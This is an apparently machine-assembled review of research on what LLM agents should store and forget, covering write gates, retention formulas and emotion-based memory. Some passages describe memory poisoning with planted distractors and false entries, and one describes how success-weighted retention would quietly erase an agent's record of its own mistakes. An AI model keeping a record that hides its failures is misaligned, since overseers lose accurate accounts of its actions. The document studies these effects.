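This is one of the better-controlled tests of a write gate because it includes the random and regular versions. Storing any episodes accounts for 5 of the 8.5 points gained in accuracy, and choosing them by surprise accounts for the other 3.5. Surprise also improved the answers about time, which the other two methods made worse. The gate kept about 1.3 episodes a minute, or 1.7% of all frames. The test used only seven recordings, but the result is more convincing because the questions were not written specifically about surprising events.

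The gate compares each moment only with the recent past, so a surprising object triggers a new episode each time it reappears. It is also worse at finding boundaries that depend on meaning. In a separate test, the surprise score found event boundaries in everyday videos better than methods trained on labelled examples, but several trained methods did better on Olympic footage, where a boundary might be the change from running to jumping. This weakness matters for an agent's record because, in Conway and colleagues' model, people form episodic memories when they switch goals, and such a switch may look or sound ordinary.

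Surprise also doesn't determine how much to store. *AURA* (2026), another robot memory, trains a small network to decide when to write and penalises it for writing on more than about 15% of steps, a limit the designer still chooses.

### Reward prediction error

In neuroscience, a reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Song and Xin (2026), in *D-MEM*, borrow the term for a gate that sends conversation turns down a fast or a slow route. Their formula is

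RPE = utility × (surprise + β)

capped at 1, and the software sets it to 0 if the utility is too low. A language model estimates utility by judging whether the information will matter for moments, weeks or months. Surprise measures how far a turn is from its closest stored entry, relative to recent turns. β is a constant, for instance 0.4, that gives useful but unsurprising turns some chance. Despite its name, the formula contains no reward and no prediction of one, and is really novelty multiplied by a model's guess about usefulness.

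Turns that score below 0.3 skip the main memory, and their raw text goes into a temporary buffer. Those from 0.3 up to 0.7 take the fast route, in which the software writes a simple note. Those at 0.7 or above take the slow route, in which a model links the new note to older ones and revises them. A turn with a utility of 0.9 and a surprise of 0.6 scores 0.90 and takes the slow route. A passing remark about someone's job, with a utility of 0.3 and an average surprise of 0.5, scores 0.27 and goes into the buffer.

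Song and Xin added chatter to LoCoMo until three quarters of the turns were fillers, brief status updates or irrelevant remarks. On this version, D-MEM used about 80% fewer tokens than A-MEM (319,000 against 1,648,000), and its answers scored slightly higher (0.369 against 0.336 on a scale from 0 to 1). D-MEM's gate skipped 53.9% of the real turns and only 43.2% of the added ones, so the lower token use does not show that it recognised the chatter. Song and Xin explain that some of the generated chatter sounded plausible enough to seem useful, while many real turns were small talk.

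So better filtering cannot explain the improved answers. D-MEM also adds a keyword search, which Song and Xin partly credit for the improvement, and they did not test the system with only the gate removed. On the original LoCoMo, D-MEM scored higher than A-MEM on questions that combine several facts (42.7 against 27.0 out of 100) but much lower on questions about a single fact (21.6 against 44.7). Song and Xin attribute that loss to skipped turns containing simple facts, such as a person's occupation. They expect lowering the first threshold to 0.2 to recover much of the loss, but they do not report a test. The remark about someone's job would pass at that setting.

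### Several signals at once

True Memory, which Adler and Zehavi (2026), in *Storage Is Not Memory*, describe, combines novelty, salience and prediction error. It measures novelty by compression. The software takes the stored messages closest to the new one, compresses them with and without it, and checks how much larger the file becomes. A message that repeats what is already there adds little. The salience score depends mainly on what kind of statement a message is. Among short messages, a commitment gets 0.8, a correction 0.6, a question 0.2 and mere noise 0.02. The prediction error measures whether a message makes a different claim about a subject already in the store. The gate admits a message if

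(0.25 × novelty + 0.20 × salience + 0.30 × prediction error) / 0.75 ≥ 0.30

and if its salience is at least 0.10. The threshold is slightly lower for corrections, decisions and statements about relationships. An already recorded promise might have a novelty of 0.10, a salience of 0.80 and a prediction error of 0.05. It would score 0.27 and fail.

Adler and Zehavi report that the whole gate separates messages worth keeping from the rest with an AUC of 0.816. Compression alone reached 0.788, while ordinary embedding-based novelty reached only 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. They attribute this to "ok" looking novel because it is unlike any stored fact, while an important update resembles the fact it updates. SAGE probably avoids the problem with messages like "ok" because a model extracts facts from the conversation before the gate scores them. The problem with updates remains, and Wang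 and colleagues acknowledge that their gate may drop a distinct fact if its embedding is close to another's.

The gate's effect on the finished system is unclear. Adler and Zehavi use it in production but switched it off for every benchmark result in their paper, because those benchmarks reward a system for remembering everything. They also argue against memory systems that reduce conversations to facts as they arrive, since nobody can recover what was left out. The same objection applies to the messages their own gate rejects.

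Zhang and colleagues tested their gate by removing signals one at a time. The gate adds up a model's estimate of usefulness, support from the conversation, novelty, recency and content type. The full version scored 0.583 on a measure that combines the share of admitted items that people had marked as worth keeping and the share of all marked items that the gate admitted. It scored 0.555 without novelty and 0.476 without content type, so in ordinary conversation the kind of statement is a better guide to its value than how new it is. The content type signal follows a simple rule that favours lasting preferences and facts about identity over passing states. An agent doing database work would need different categories, such as failures, permissions and promises.

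### Gating by source

Zahn and Chana's experiment, from March 2026, has the most dramatic results of any in this group. They give each incoming item K a score

S(K) = w₁ · reputation + w₂ · novelty + w₃ · reliability

Reputation reflects the contributor's verification, past accuracy and affiliations. Novelty is one minus the highest similarity to anything in the active store. Reliability is the source's quality tier, based for example on whether it has been peer reviewed. The weights w can vary, but in the experiments most of the weight was on reputation.

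Items that reach the threshold enter the active store, and the rest go to an archive that ordinary searches ignore. Zahn and Chana suggest that a designer without labelled examples start with a threshold of at least 0.6 and lower it if the store proves too sparse. When a new item updates an old one, the software moves the old one to the archive and links the two in both directions. It can then use the resulting chain of versions to answer questions about earlier states, such as who ran a company before its current chief executive. In a test with 50 subjects and three versions of each, the system with version chains answered every question about the past, and a system that overwrote old versions answered none. This result follows directly from the design, but the chains are useful for an agent that has to explain an old decision. If the agent connected to the wrong database in March, the chain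 can show which address it had on file then.

The main test contained 10 facts from reputable sources and 40 distractors. The distractors were false or outdated statements from sources of low reputation, written to resemble the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered the questions from what a search retrieved and also judged the answers. The gate admitted all 10 facts and only 2 to 4 distractors, and accuracy rose from 13.3% without the gate to 100% with it.

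Zahn and Chana then varied the number of distractors and repeated the test with other material. They used facts from Wikipedia, claims from research papers published after the model's training data ended, and invented measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Each cell shows accuracy without the gate, then with it.

| Distractors per true fact | Original test | Wikipedia | New research papers | Invented drug data |
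|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% → 100% | 98.6% → 98.2% | 94.8% → 98.0% | 98.6% → 98.8% |
| 4 | 16.7% → 100% | 84.9% → 97.7% | 71.6% → 97.6% | 63.0% → 98.2% |
| 8 | 0% → 100% | 72.6% → 97.7% | 45.2% → 93.6% | 32.0% → 96.6% |

The gate makes a large difference when there are many distractors but almost none when there are few. It helps most when the model has no prior knowledge of the subject, as with the invented drug data.

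The original test is small. Its main comparison used three random repetitions, and the results for each number of distractors came from a single run. Later tests on other material are more solid, since most used five runs, and they had similar results.

The design of the test is a bigger problem than its size. True facts came from reputable sources and false ones from disreputable sources, and the gate relied mainly on reputation, so the score came close to containing the answer. Zahn and Chana acknowledge this and ran an ablation, a test that removes part of the system. On Wikipedia, dropping the reliability label lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 96.4%, still well above the 85.2% without a gate. They present this as the result without source metadata, but the gate still had the reputation score, which also describes the source. In a harsher test on the original material, reputation alone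 gave 94% and novelty alone gave 58%, varying widely between runs.

They also tested what happens when reputable sources make mistakes. Accuracy dropped from 98% to 78% when 5% of the trusted items were false, and to 30% when 30% were false, because the gate relies on the reputations it receives.

Zahn and Chana also compared the gate with a system that stored everything and had a model check each retrieved passage before answering. With eight distractors per fact, that system scored 0% on the original material and 80.2% on the drug data. They argue, correctly, that a check after retrieval cannot recover a fact that the search missed. But the checking model judged the passages' text, while the gate had the source scores. A search that excluded low-scoring sources could hide almost the same distractors without removing anything from the store. The experiment therefore strongly supports using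 information about sources, but gives weaker support for using it when writing to the store.

The items were facts, not episodes, which matters most for an autobiographical record. The gate had to separate true statements from false ones, but the coding agent's deletion of the customer table and its renaming of a column both happened. Both entries also come from the same agent's log, so reputation cannot rank one above the other. Of the three signals, only novelty could, and it was the weakest. Reputation would still help with material of mixed reliability, such as a claim on an unknown web page or a guess the agent made before checking.

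### Wrong admissions and wrong rejections

A gate can admit a useless memory or reject one the agent later needs. Zhang and colleagues measured both errors at different thresholds. Their precision and recall figures convert into counts per 100 candidate memories, 36 of which were worth keeping.

| Threshold | Admitted | Worth keeping but rejected | Not worth keeping but admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
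| 0.40 | 100 | 0 | 64 |
| 0.50 | 93 | 1 | 58 |
| 0.55 | 83 | 2 | 49 |
| 0.60 | 76 | 6 | 46 |
| 0.65 | 57 | 15 | 36 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 20 | 26 |

Up to a threshold of 0.55, the gate works as intended, removing 15 useless items and 2 useful ones. Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.70 removes another 23 useless items but also 18 useful ones. That is 47% of the remaining useless items and 53% of the remaining useful ones, so deleting at random would work as well.

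How strict a gate should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A medical agent must not miss a drug allergy, as Du notes, but a casual chat assistant can miss a good deal without much harm. Zahn and Chana consider wrongly admitting an item a more lasting error than wrongly rejecting one, because rejected items stay in the archive while bad entries keep interfering with searches. Whether bad entries last depends on the system, since a later cleaning pass can remove them.

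Bad entries do the most damage when an agent learns from its own notes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that answer questions from a store and write their answers back into it. One gate they tried admitted only new entries that agreed with the existing ones. With this gate, a store that was mostly false became 99.3% false with every model they tested. Labelling entries by origin helped only when the labels were correlated with truth, which fits Zahn and Chana's result with unreliable sources.

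Archiving makes wrong rejections less serious, because a person or a later process can still find the item. Zahn and Chana compared archiving with deletion and found the same accuracy on the main task, as expected, since the active store was identical. They did not test whether their system could detect when it needed an archived item and retrieve it. Until something searches the archive, archiving an item helps the agent no more than deleting it would, though an auditor can still inspect it.

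If a search of D-MEM's main memory returns only weak matches, the software gives the model a buffer of the turns that the gate skipped. This can help with a question about a skipped remark, but it fails if the main memory contains a convincing wrong answer, because then the search looks successful. The buffer also discards its oldest text as new text arrives, so it helps less with older turns.

Text takes up so little storage that most agents can archive all of it, but video takes up too much. *BetaMem* (2026) describes a robot archive with a size limit, where the software can keep a full image, crop it, lower its quality, or delete it and keep only a summary. A crop might preserve the colour of a key fob and lose the rest of the hallway. Such an archive needs its own selection rule, which can fail in the same ways as the gate.

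### Benchmark conversations and months of work

Most of these tests use conversations short enough that a gate isn't needed. A LoCoMo conversation runs to about 26,000 tokens, and current models can read many times that at once. With its gate off, the best version of True Memory answered 93.0% of the LoCoMo questions correctly, and so did the same model when it read the whole conversation. On such a test, a gate can reduce costs but can hardly improve the answers.

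The order of events also differs from real use. In the conversational tests of *Harness the Memory* (2026), the software writes everything before the first question arrives. A working agent alternates between reading and writing, and what it remembers affects what happens to it next. If a gate rejects the entry about the deleted table, the agent may repeat the mistake, and the repetition becomes a new episode. A fixed transcript cannot show this, because its later events stay the same whatever the gate rejects. Zahn and Chana come closest to testing growth over time. They added 2,500 items of drug data in ten batches, and the gate's advantage stayed at around 35 points. But the items did not depend on earlier answers, and the sources' reputations never changed.

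Small flaws in a test can also make an agent's memory look better than it is. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports an audit of an earlier version of its own benchmark, in which the distractors carried a literal marker that a scoring rule could pick up. The strongest methods also had access to the complete history, while the weakest had only a limited part of it. Averages can mislead too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, most runs ended either nearly free of false entries or nearly full of them, and the overall average described only 8.2% of the runs. That average is a poor guide for a company with a single agent, which gets only one run.

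Benchmarks usually count every question equally, so forgetting an allergy lowers the score by the same amount as forgetting a favourite film. A better test would run two copies of the same agent on similar work for several months, one that filters what it stores and one that stores everything. Researchers would keep a raw log of both and count the failures that an entry the filter rejected would have prevented, weighting each failure by the harm it caused.

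## Experiments on deciding what to keep

A retention rule may have more information to use than a write gate, because by the time the store fills up, the software may have a record of how often the agent has recalled an entry and whether later events contradicted it. But, like a gate, the rule has to act before the next task is known. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) contrasts this with retrieval, where the software already has a query to rank the entries against. Suppose the coding agent's store is full, and it must discard either the entry about the deleted customer table or a note on the format of the monthly sales report. The agent will need the first for a database migration and the second for the next report, and either job could come next.

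The simplest way to avoid this choice is to keep everything and select only at retrieval.

### The case for keeping everything

An agent that writes 100,000 tokens of text a day produces roughly 150 megabytes in a year, which costs almost nothing to store. But deletion is permanent. *CrystalMem* (2026) describes cloud agents that lose abilities when their storage allowance shrinks and do not automatically regain them when it grows again.

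The best evidence for keeping the raw record comes from *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared six memory systems, including MemoryBank, Mem0 and A-MEM, with a plain search of the original conversation. The six systems use a model to rewrite the conversation as summaries, facts or linked notes. The plain search indexed every turn unchanged and retrieved the ten most similar to the question. On LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions that each come with a long chat history, 78.0% of answers were correct with the plain search and 64.0% with the best of the six systems. On a second benchmark, BEAM, the results were closer, at 56.2% and 53.9%. The six systems took between 6 minutes and three and a half hours to process each LongMemEval-S history, while the plain search needed no model calls before the first question.

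Much of plain search's lead over the memory systems came from a good search method. With a weaker embedding model, plain search scored 63.2% on LongMemEval-S, slightly below the best memory system. When both approaches used the same search method and 1,000 tokens of retrieved text, the best plain search scored 73.2% and the best memory system 69.0%. The memory systems were better at detecting when the history did not contain an answer, and they helped most when the answering model was very small or had little room for text.

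An agent can also store its whole history without reading all of it to answer a question. When Zhou and colleagues put up to 100,000 tokens of history straight into the prompt, accuracy on LongMemEval-S fell to 22.2%. The answering model was small by current standards, and larger ones handle long inputs much better, but even this model did well when a search first picked out the relevant turns.

The experiment tested rewriting, not deletion, and the researchers switched off MemoryBank's forgetting rule, but the results still show how information gets lost. In one test on BEAM, they skipped the search and gave the answering model whatever each system had made from the relevant turns. With four of the six systems, the model still did substantially worse than with the original turns, so those systems had lost information that better search could not recover. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always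 Needed?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about information that a system discards or distorts when storing it. It also notes that raw histories raise privacy concerns, which can be a reason to delete an entry however useful it is.

An agent may fail to use what it retrieves, even with a complete store and a good search. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, built a simple memory called BRIDGE, which keeps the raw text alongside short notes and never replaces an old fact with a new one. It did about as well as more complex systems on two standard recall benchmarks and better than the best memory system on a third. They then tested it with rules that a user had mentioned once in passing, such as that every public address of a web service needs a limit on the number of requests. The later task did not mention the rule. BRIDGE retrieved the rule in all 20 scenarios they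 checked, but the model did not reliably apply it. LangMem, which stores separate facts, did better on these tests, and BRIDGE closed most of the gap once the software displayed the rule more prominently. So the coding agent could have the record of its accident in the prompt and still fail to check the connection.

### When old entries mislead

An entry can become false after the agent writes it, and a search will still find it because it is on the right subject. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm this does. In each of 50 runs, a simulated agent worked through 160 tasks and recorded which tool had worked for which kind of task. During one phase of 40 tasks, the previously correct tool stopped working without warning.

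| Memory | Success during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps every entry active | 21.0% |
| Replaces an entry after a new success | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clears the memory after a failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

An agent with a complete memory therefore did worse than one with no memory, although it had done well before the reversal, when its entries were still correct. A version of the experiment with real files and tools gave nearly the same results.

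TEPA gives each entry a key, such as the type of task, and a value, such as the tool that worked. It counts the later observations that support the entry (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The software withdraws an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. For a tool that had worked ten times, q would fall below 0.3 only after 25 failures, so the check on recent results triggers most withdrawals after a sudden change. Withdrawn entries go to an archive, and the software can restore them if they become correct again.

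The reversal test probably exaggerates the danger for a language model. A scripted program chose the tools, and it could not infer that a tool which worked in March and failed yesterday might have changed. Dates and order can help a model make that inference. When Liu and colleagues stopped showing BRIDGE's retrieved entries in chronological order, its score on questions about updated facts fell by 7.7 points. The replacement rule in the table was also weak. It recorded only successes, so the old entry stayed until the agent happened to succeed with another tool.

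In a further test of TEPA, a language model answered questions about facts that had changed. Keeping everything active gave 58.3% correct answers, while TEPA and a rule that always kept the newest fact both gave 89.0%. So outdated entries mislead language models too, but a simpler rule is enough when the new facts are stated explicitly. On a much longer version of this test, the model answered no questions correctly with TEPA, compared with 35.0% with the complete memory. In a test with changing user preferences, TEPA did no better overall than having no memory.

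*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system that keeps the whole source text and decides for each question which facts to hide. If someone has changed jobs, the system hides the old employer when asked about the current one, but includes it when asked about the person's career. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the system correctly answered 93.6% of LongMemEval's questions about updated facts. When it stopped hiding replaced facts, the score fell to 60.3%, and it fell by 23 points on each of two other tests. Part of the drop comes from the design of the comparison, because the software labelled the outdated facts as active, which removed a clue that the model would have had in a dated log.

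In another comparison in the same paper, accuracy fell by 11.5 to 18 points when the model had to prepare its notes before seeing the question rather than after. Preparing notes afterwards, however, requires the model to reread the history for every question. This is manageable for a single conversation but takes a lot of computation for months of work, and an agent with a fixed storage limit cannot reread entries it has already dropped.

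### Scoring memories without knowing the question

Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, tested directly which memories to keep when the future question is unknown. They give each memory m a value

V(m) = w₁f₁(m) + w₂f₂(m) + … + w₇f₇(m)

where each f is a factor between 0 and 1 and each w is its weight. They took the seven factors from research on what people remember. Three of them need information that the experiment did not have, such as a record of past retrievals, so they stayed at zero. The last column of the table shows how much of the relevant evidence survived when the software used a single factor to choose what to keep.

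| Factor | How the software measured it | Learned weight | Evidence kept by this factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Statements by the user rank above statements by the model | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| Emotional intensity | Strength of feeling times arousal, estimated from the wording | 0.55 | 20.1% |
| Self/user relevance | Similarity to the average of the user's turns | 0.23 | 51.8% |
| Goal relevance | Similarity to the topic of the session | 0.00 | 28.6% |
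| Value alignment | Not measured | – | – |
| Task utility | Not measured | – | – |
| Usage history | Not measured | – | – |

The test used the 479 LongMemEval-S questions whose histories have at least one turn marked as evidence for the answer. Each history has about 500 turns, and the software kept the 30% with the highest value. To learn the weights, it started with equal ones, changed them at random and kept any change that saved more of the evidence. Chen and Cheng trained the weights on half the questions, tested them on the other half and repeated this with 20 different splits.

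In the first test, the software measured goal relevance by comparing each turn with the future question. Goal relevance alone kept 97.9% of the evidence, and the learned mix kept 99.3%. But this tests retrieval, because an agent deciding what to forget has not yet seen the question. When the software could compare turns only with the topic of their session, goal relevance alone kept 28.6%, slightly less than the 30% expected by chance. The learned mix kept 77.0%, equal weights 65.7% and a rule that kept the most recent turns 36.8%. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) finds the same flaw in research on compressing a model's working memory of a conversation, where most tests of long-range recall let the question influence what the software keeps.

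#### Why emotion gets a large weight

Emotional intensity alone did worse than chance, yet it received the second-largest weight. Chen and Cheng explain that a weight measures what a factor adds when combined with the others, which can differ from how well it ranks memories alone. An invented example with room for only one of three turns shows how this could happen. The last column uses the learned weights for these two factors.

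| Turn | Reliability | Emotion | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's enthusiastic advice | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| The user mentions a serious allergy | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| The user says thank you | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

Reliability pushes down the model's advice but does not separate the user's two turns. Emotion then selects the allergy from those two. Without reliability, emotion would keep the model's advice instead.

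The weights also depend on the scale of each factor. Emotional intensity is the product of two numbers and may usually be small, so it may need a large weight to have any effect. The paper does not report results for the mix without emotion, so emotion's contribution is unknown. The result supports using emotion as one signal among several, but not as the only rule for what to keep.

#### From chat histories to an agent's own past

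The experiment measured how much evidence survived, not how well the agent answered questions. To answer well, an agent has to keep the right turn, but it also has to find and use it. The weighted sum of four factors clearly outperformed simpler rules on this measure, and a small neural network using the same factors did about as well (77.3% against 77.0%).

The learned weights may not suit an autobiographical record. According to Chen and Cheng, the evidence in LongMemEval consists mostly of facts that users stated about themselves, so a rule that rates users' statements as more reliable than the model's works well there. A coding agent's record consists largely of its own actions and reports, and the same rule would give a low reliability score to the agent's account of deleting the customer table. Chen and Cheng suggest that a coding agent might benefit more from task utility and goal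 relevance, but they tested only chat histories.

### A worked forgetting formula

To choose what to drop, Chen and Cheng combine the value with age and use:

forget(m) = age^0.7 / ((1 + r)(1 + βV))

Age is in days, r is the number of times the agent has retrieved the memory, and β sets how strongly value protects it. The software drops the memories with the highest scores first. The examples below are invented and use β = 5.

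| Memory | Age in days | r | V | Forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted table, recalled twice | 30 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Meeting moved to Thursday | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.44 |
| Old meeting note | 120 | 0 | 0.1 | 19.0 |
| Deleted table, never recalled | 730 | 0 | 0.8 | 20.2 |

The agent discards the three-day-old note about the meeting first and keeps the month-old accident. The accident's two recalls matter as much as its value here. Without them, the accident would score 2.16 and the agent would discard it before the note.

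The formula levels off slowly, as Anderson and Schooler found human forgetting does, unlike MemoryBank's exponential. But it also has the weakness with rare events. An entry's value divides its score by a fixed amount, while its age keeps increasing the score. After two years without being recalled, the accident ranks below a four-month-old note about a meeting. A designer could exempt entries about serious harm from the age term.

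Chen and Cheng did not test this formula. In their experiment, the software ranked the turns by V alone, so the 77.0% does not show whether 0.7 is a good exponent or how the age and recall terms should interact.

### Learning from the agent's results

Some agents learn what to keep from how well they perform. An early example, *A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems* (Kim, Cochez and colleagues, 2023), simulated a room in which 64 people kept moving their belongings. The agent saw one item at a time and then had to say where something was. It could store each observation as an episode (Bob's laptop was on the desk at a certain time), store it as a general fact (laptops are usually on desks) or forget it. It learned by earning a point for every correct answer.

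When it could store up to 32 memories, the agent scored an average of 109 out of 128, or 116 if it started with some general knowledge. Both versions beat rules that always stored episodes, always stored general facts or chose at random. An agent with unlimited memory could have answered every question, so even the better version lost 12 points because its memory was limited. The room followed fixed routines, which made it easier to learn what would be useful later.

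In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) asks when a learned rule for keeping memories is worth using. The agent performed household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and could keep 50 past attempts. The rule, TraceRetain, scored each attempt by features such as its success, age, number of recalls and similarity to other entries. In ordinary use, memory clearly helped. Averaged over two runs of 100 tasks, the agent completed 86 without memory and between 96 and 97.5 with an unlimited store, a learned rule or a rule that dropped the oldest entry. The differences between these memory methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

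Reddy then added three invented failures to the store after every real attempt. Retrieval precision is the share of the five retrieved entries that are relevant.

| Store | Precision, clean | Precision, polluted | Tasks completed, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 20.2% | 12.4% | 95 of 100 |
| Drops the oldest of 50 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 94 of 100 |
| Learned rule, keeps 50 | 16.9% | 16.6% | 97 of 100 |
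| No memory | – | – | 88 of 100 |

The invented failures had the same task descriptions as the real attempts, so searching the unlimited store for the entries most similar to the current task returned many failures. The learned rule kept its precision because it removed failed attempts. Even so, the agent completed about the same number of tasks with each kind of memory, though this part of the experiment used only one run.

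Reddy acknowledges that the pollution favoured the learned rule. The rule could use an entry's success as a feature, all the added entries were failures, and the precision measure counted only successful attempts as relevant. The result shows that a retention rule can remove bad entries when they are reliably labelled. Real failures are more complicated because some contain the warning the agent needs most.

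If success raises an entry's score and failure lowers it, an agent keeping an autobiographical record will gradually lose the evidence of its own mistakes. The coding agent's store would keep a hundred clean database changes and drop the accident. This would bias the record in the agent's favour, even though nobody intended it and the agent never judged its own work. A designer could avoid this by scoring each failure by whether recalling it prevents later ones.

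The form in which an entry is kept also matters. *Learning What Not to Forget* tested a small learned rule that removes whole pieces of an agent's context and leaves the rest word for word, and attributes much of the rule's success to the exact wording. On fourteen tasks, the agent succeeded only with this rule, while compression and a preference for recent text had lost details it needed.

### Storing what a model cannot predict

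An agent may not need to store what it can work out again. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea with a world model, which predicts what an agent will see next from what it has already seen and done. For example, after an agent clicks a button on a familiar website, most of the page looks as expected. The software converts each observation into a fixed set of codes, stores some of them and uses the world model to fill in the rest when the agent recalls the episode.

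An unpredictable detail can still be useless, so the rule also considers how much an error would matter. It stores a code if

chance of a wrong prediction × effect on later answers ≥ λ × expected storage in bits

where λ sets how much an error has to matter to justify the space. The actual codes are abstract, but two invented items show the principle, with λ at 0.2. The world model has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a payment went through. An error would have an effect of 2, and storing the result takes half a bit. The left side is 0.2 and the right side 0.1, so the software stores it. For a changing advertisement, the chance of error is 90%, the effect 0.1 and the cost 6 bits. The left side is 0.09 and the right side 1.2, so the software leaves it out.

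Zeng and colleagues compared MemoWM's rule with simpler ones, adjusting each so that it reduced answer quality by the same amount. Selecting by uncertainty alone needed 42.0% more storage than MemoWM, which was worse than selecting at random (33.1% more). In the robot experiment by Gorlo and colleagues, selecting by surprise had worked better than chance, but there it was used to select whole moments of a recording. Within a single observation, many of the least predictable details may be noise.

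Across five benchmarks, MemoWM answered 42.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for the best of twelve other systems. It used less than half the storage of the most compact of those systems. Most of the saving came from the compact codes. On one benchmark, the codes reduced storage from 262.5 to 6.2 kilobits per observation, and the world model and selection rule reduced it further to 4.3.

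The world model fills the gaps in such a memory with guesses. It recovered only 14.2% of the omitted codes exactly, although accuracy on the same benchmark was just 0.09 points lower than with all the codes stored. Conway and Pleydell-Pearce similarly describe human memories as constructions that draw on general knowledge, and the risk is similar too. If the software omits an unusual detail, the agent will recall what normally happens. The estimates of which errors matter come from earlier questions, so they may not cover a kind of accident that nobody has asked about before. Zeng and colleagues warn that reconstruction can introduce false details and recommend checking important memories. An agent that has to account for its actions should therefore also keep an exact log.

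### Letting users set the rule

*AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user decide what matters, whereas the methods above infer it from past questions, the agent's results or the wording of an entry. The agent keeps a written policy for each person the user deals with, such as remembering a manager's final decisions or an engineer's technical conclusions, and revises the policies each week using the user's feedback. The policies control what enters the store, so AdaMem is strictly a write rule, but a designer could also use them to decide what to delete later.

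The test used five invented stories, each covering ten weeks and six people. Adding the policies to Mem0 raised average accuracy from 80.0% to 84.35% and reduced the number of stored items by 9.27%. In a larger test with 20 stories, the gain was only about 1.5 points, and it could have been due to chance when one of the two models judged the answers.

The agent was much better at learning what users wanted than at applying it. When users stated their preferences directly, the match between the written policies and the intended ones rose from 53.3% to 95.0% over the ten weeks. But the agent rejected only 20.1% of the details it should have left out, compared with 10.9% without a policy. It kept 93.6% of the facts it should have stored.

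Chen and colleagues also tested a store that contained exactly the right facts. The model answered 96.2% of the questions correctly with this store and 96.8% when it read the whole conversation. As on LoCoMo, selection could save space but not improve the answers. The questions covered only facts that matched the users' stated preferences, which favours a rule based on those preferences. A manager who asks the coding agent to remember only final decisions might never ask about near misses, but the agent would still need to remember them to avoid accidents.

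## Experiments with emotion as the measure of significance

Emotional intensity did worse than chance when it was the only rule in Chen and Cheng's retention test. Results from other systems are mixed, partly because researchers use the word "emotion" for several different measurements.

### Where an emotional score comes from

The simplest way to measure emotion in text is a word list that gives each word a number for valence (how pleasant it is) and another for arousal (how intense it is). "Furious" and "bored" are both unpleasant, but only "furious" is intense. The software averages the numbers over a text. This ignores grammar, so "not a disaster" scores much like "a disaster". A trained model that processes whole sentences can avoid such mistakes. It can output valence and arousal, a rating for each of several emotions, or an emotion embedding, which is a vector that lies close to the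 vectors of texts with similar feelings. A designer can also simulate an internal state by giving the agent variables for anger or stress that change with events.

It also matters whose emotion the score measures. Suppose a user calmly tells a companion chatbot that her manager was furious about the deleted customer table, while the chatbot's mood variable is set to "cheerful". An entry with a single "emotion" field could hold the user's calm, the fury described in the text, or the cheerfulness attributed to the chatbot.

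### Early characters and robots

Research on emotional memory in agents is older than language models. In *Computational memory architectures for autobiographic and narrative virtual agents*, Ho (2005) gave simple virtual agents a memory for significant events to help them adapt and survive in a changing environment.

Other researchers wanted to make characters believable. Ho and Dautenhahn, in *Towards a Narrative Mind*, connected autobiographical memory to an emotion-driven planner, so that a character could rebuild its life story from significant experiences. Dias, Ho and colleagues (2007), in *I know what I did last summer*, added such a memory to FAtiMA, a program that generates a character's emotions by appraisal, which means judging an event by how it affects the character's goals. The same football result can therefore delight one character and upset another. The emotion depends on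 the character's goals rather than on how anyone words the event.

The survey *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes iCub robots with battery sensors that move more cautiously as their power runs low, although nobody programmed an emotion into them. It also describes the Affective Grow-When-Required network. The ordinary network stores typical examples and adds a new one when an input fits none of them well. The affective version gives each example a position on two emotional scales and compares emotion as well as content. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.1% on one dataset and from 80.0% to 89.3% on another. But both datasets test the recognition of people's emotions, so the result is weak evidence about which episodes an agent should keep for other work.

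### Matching the mood of a question

*Emotional RAG* (Huang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) used emotion to choose memories for role-play, in which a model imitates a character. It drew on the psychologist Gordon Bower's 1981 theory that people recall an event better when they are in the same mood as when it happened. GPT-3.5 rated every question and every memory from 1 to 10 for joy, acceptance, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. The software compared each question's ratings with each memory's using cosine similarity, combined the result with similarity of meaning and gave the model the ten best-matching memories.

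The ratings for the question reflect the interviewer's wording, not the character's mood, so the method follows Bower's theory only loosely. It also does not measure significance, because the cosine depends only on the proportions between the ratings. A mildly sad memory can therefore match a question as closely as a devastating one. The software may also retrieve the wrong sad event.

In the test, each character answered a personality questionnaire, and the researchers checked whether the resulting type matched the one chosen by a vote of a website's visitors. In a set of 32 characters, emotional matching raised the number of correct types from 11 to 15 with Qwen-72B and from 7 to 9 with ChatGLM-6B, but lowered it from 16 to 14 with GPT-3.5. On two further sets of 31 and 9 characters, each model got between zero and two more types right. The best way to combine emotion with meaning also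 varied. Adding the two scores worked best on this questionnaire but did worse than ignoring emotion on another. Li and colleagues report that a later system with an emotion embedding, Self-Reflective Emotional RAG, raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 37.5% to 50%.

### Arousal and what people call important

Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2024), in *Should RAG Chatbots Forget Unimportant Conversations?*, used intensity to decide what to keep. Their chatbot, LUFY, retains about 10% of a conversation. A model trained on 10,000 texts with human emotion labels estimates the arousal in each user message. LUFY uses this to set the strength S in MemoryBank's decay rule, e^(−t/S):

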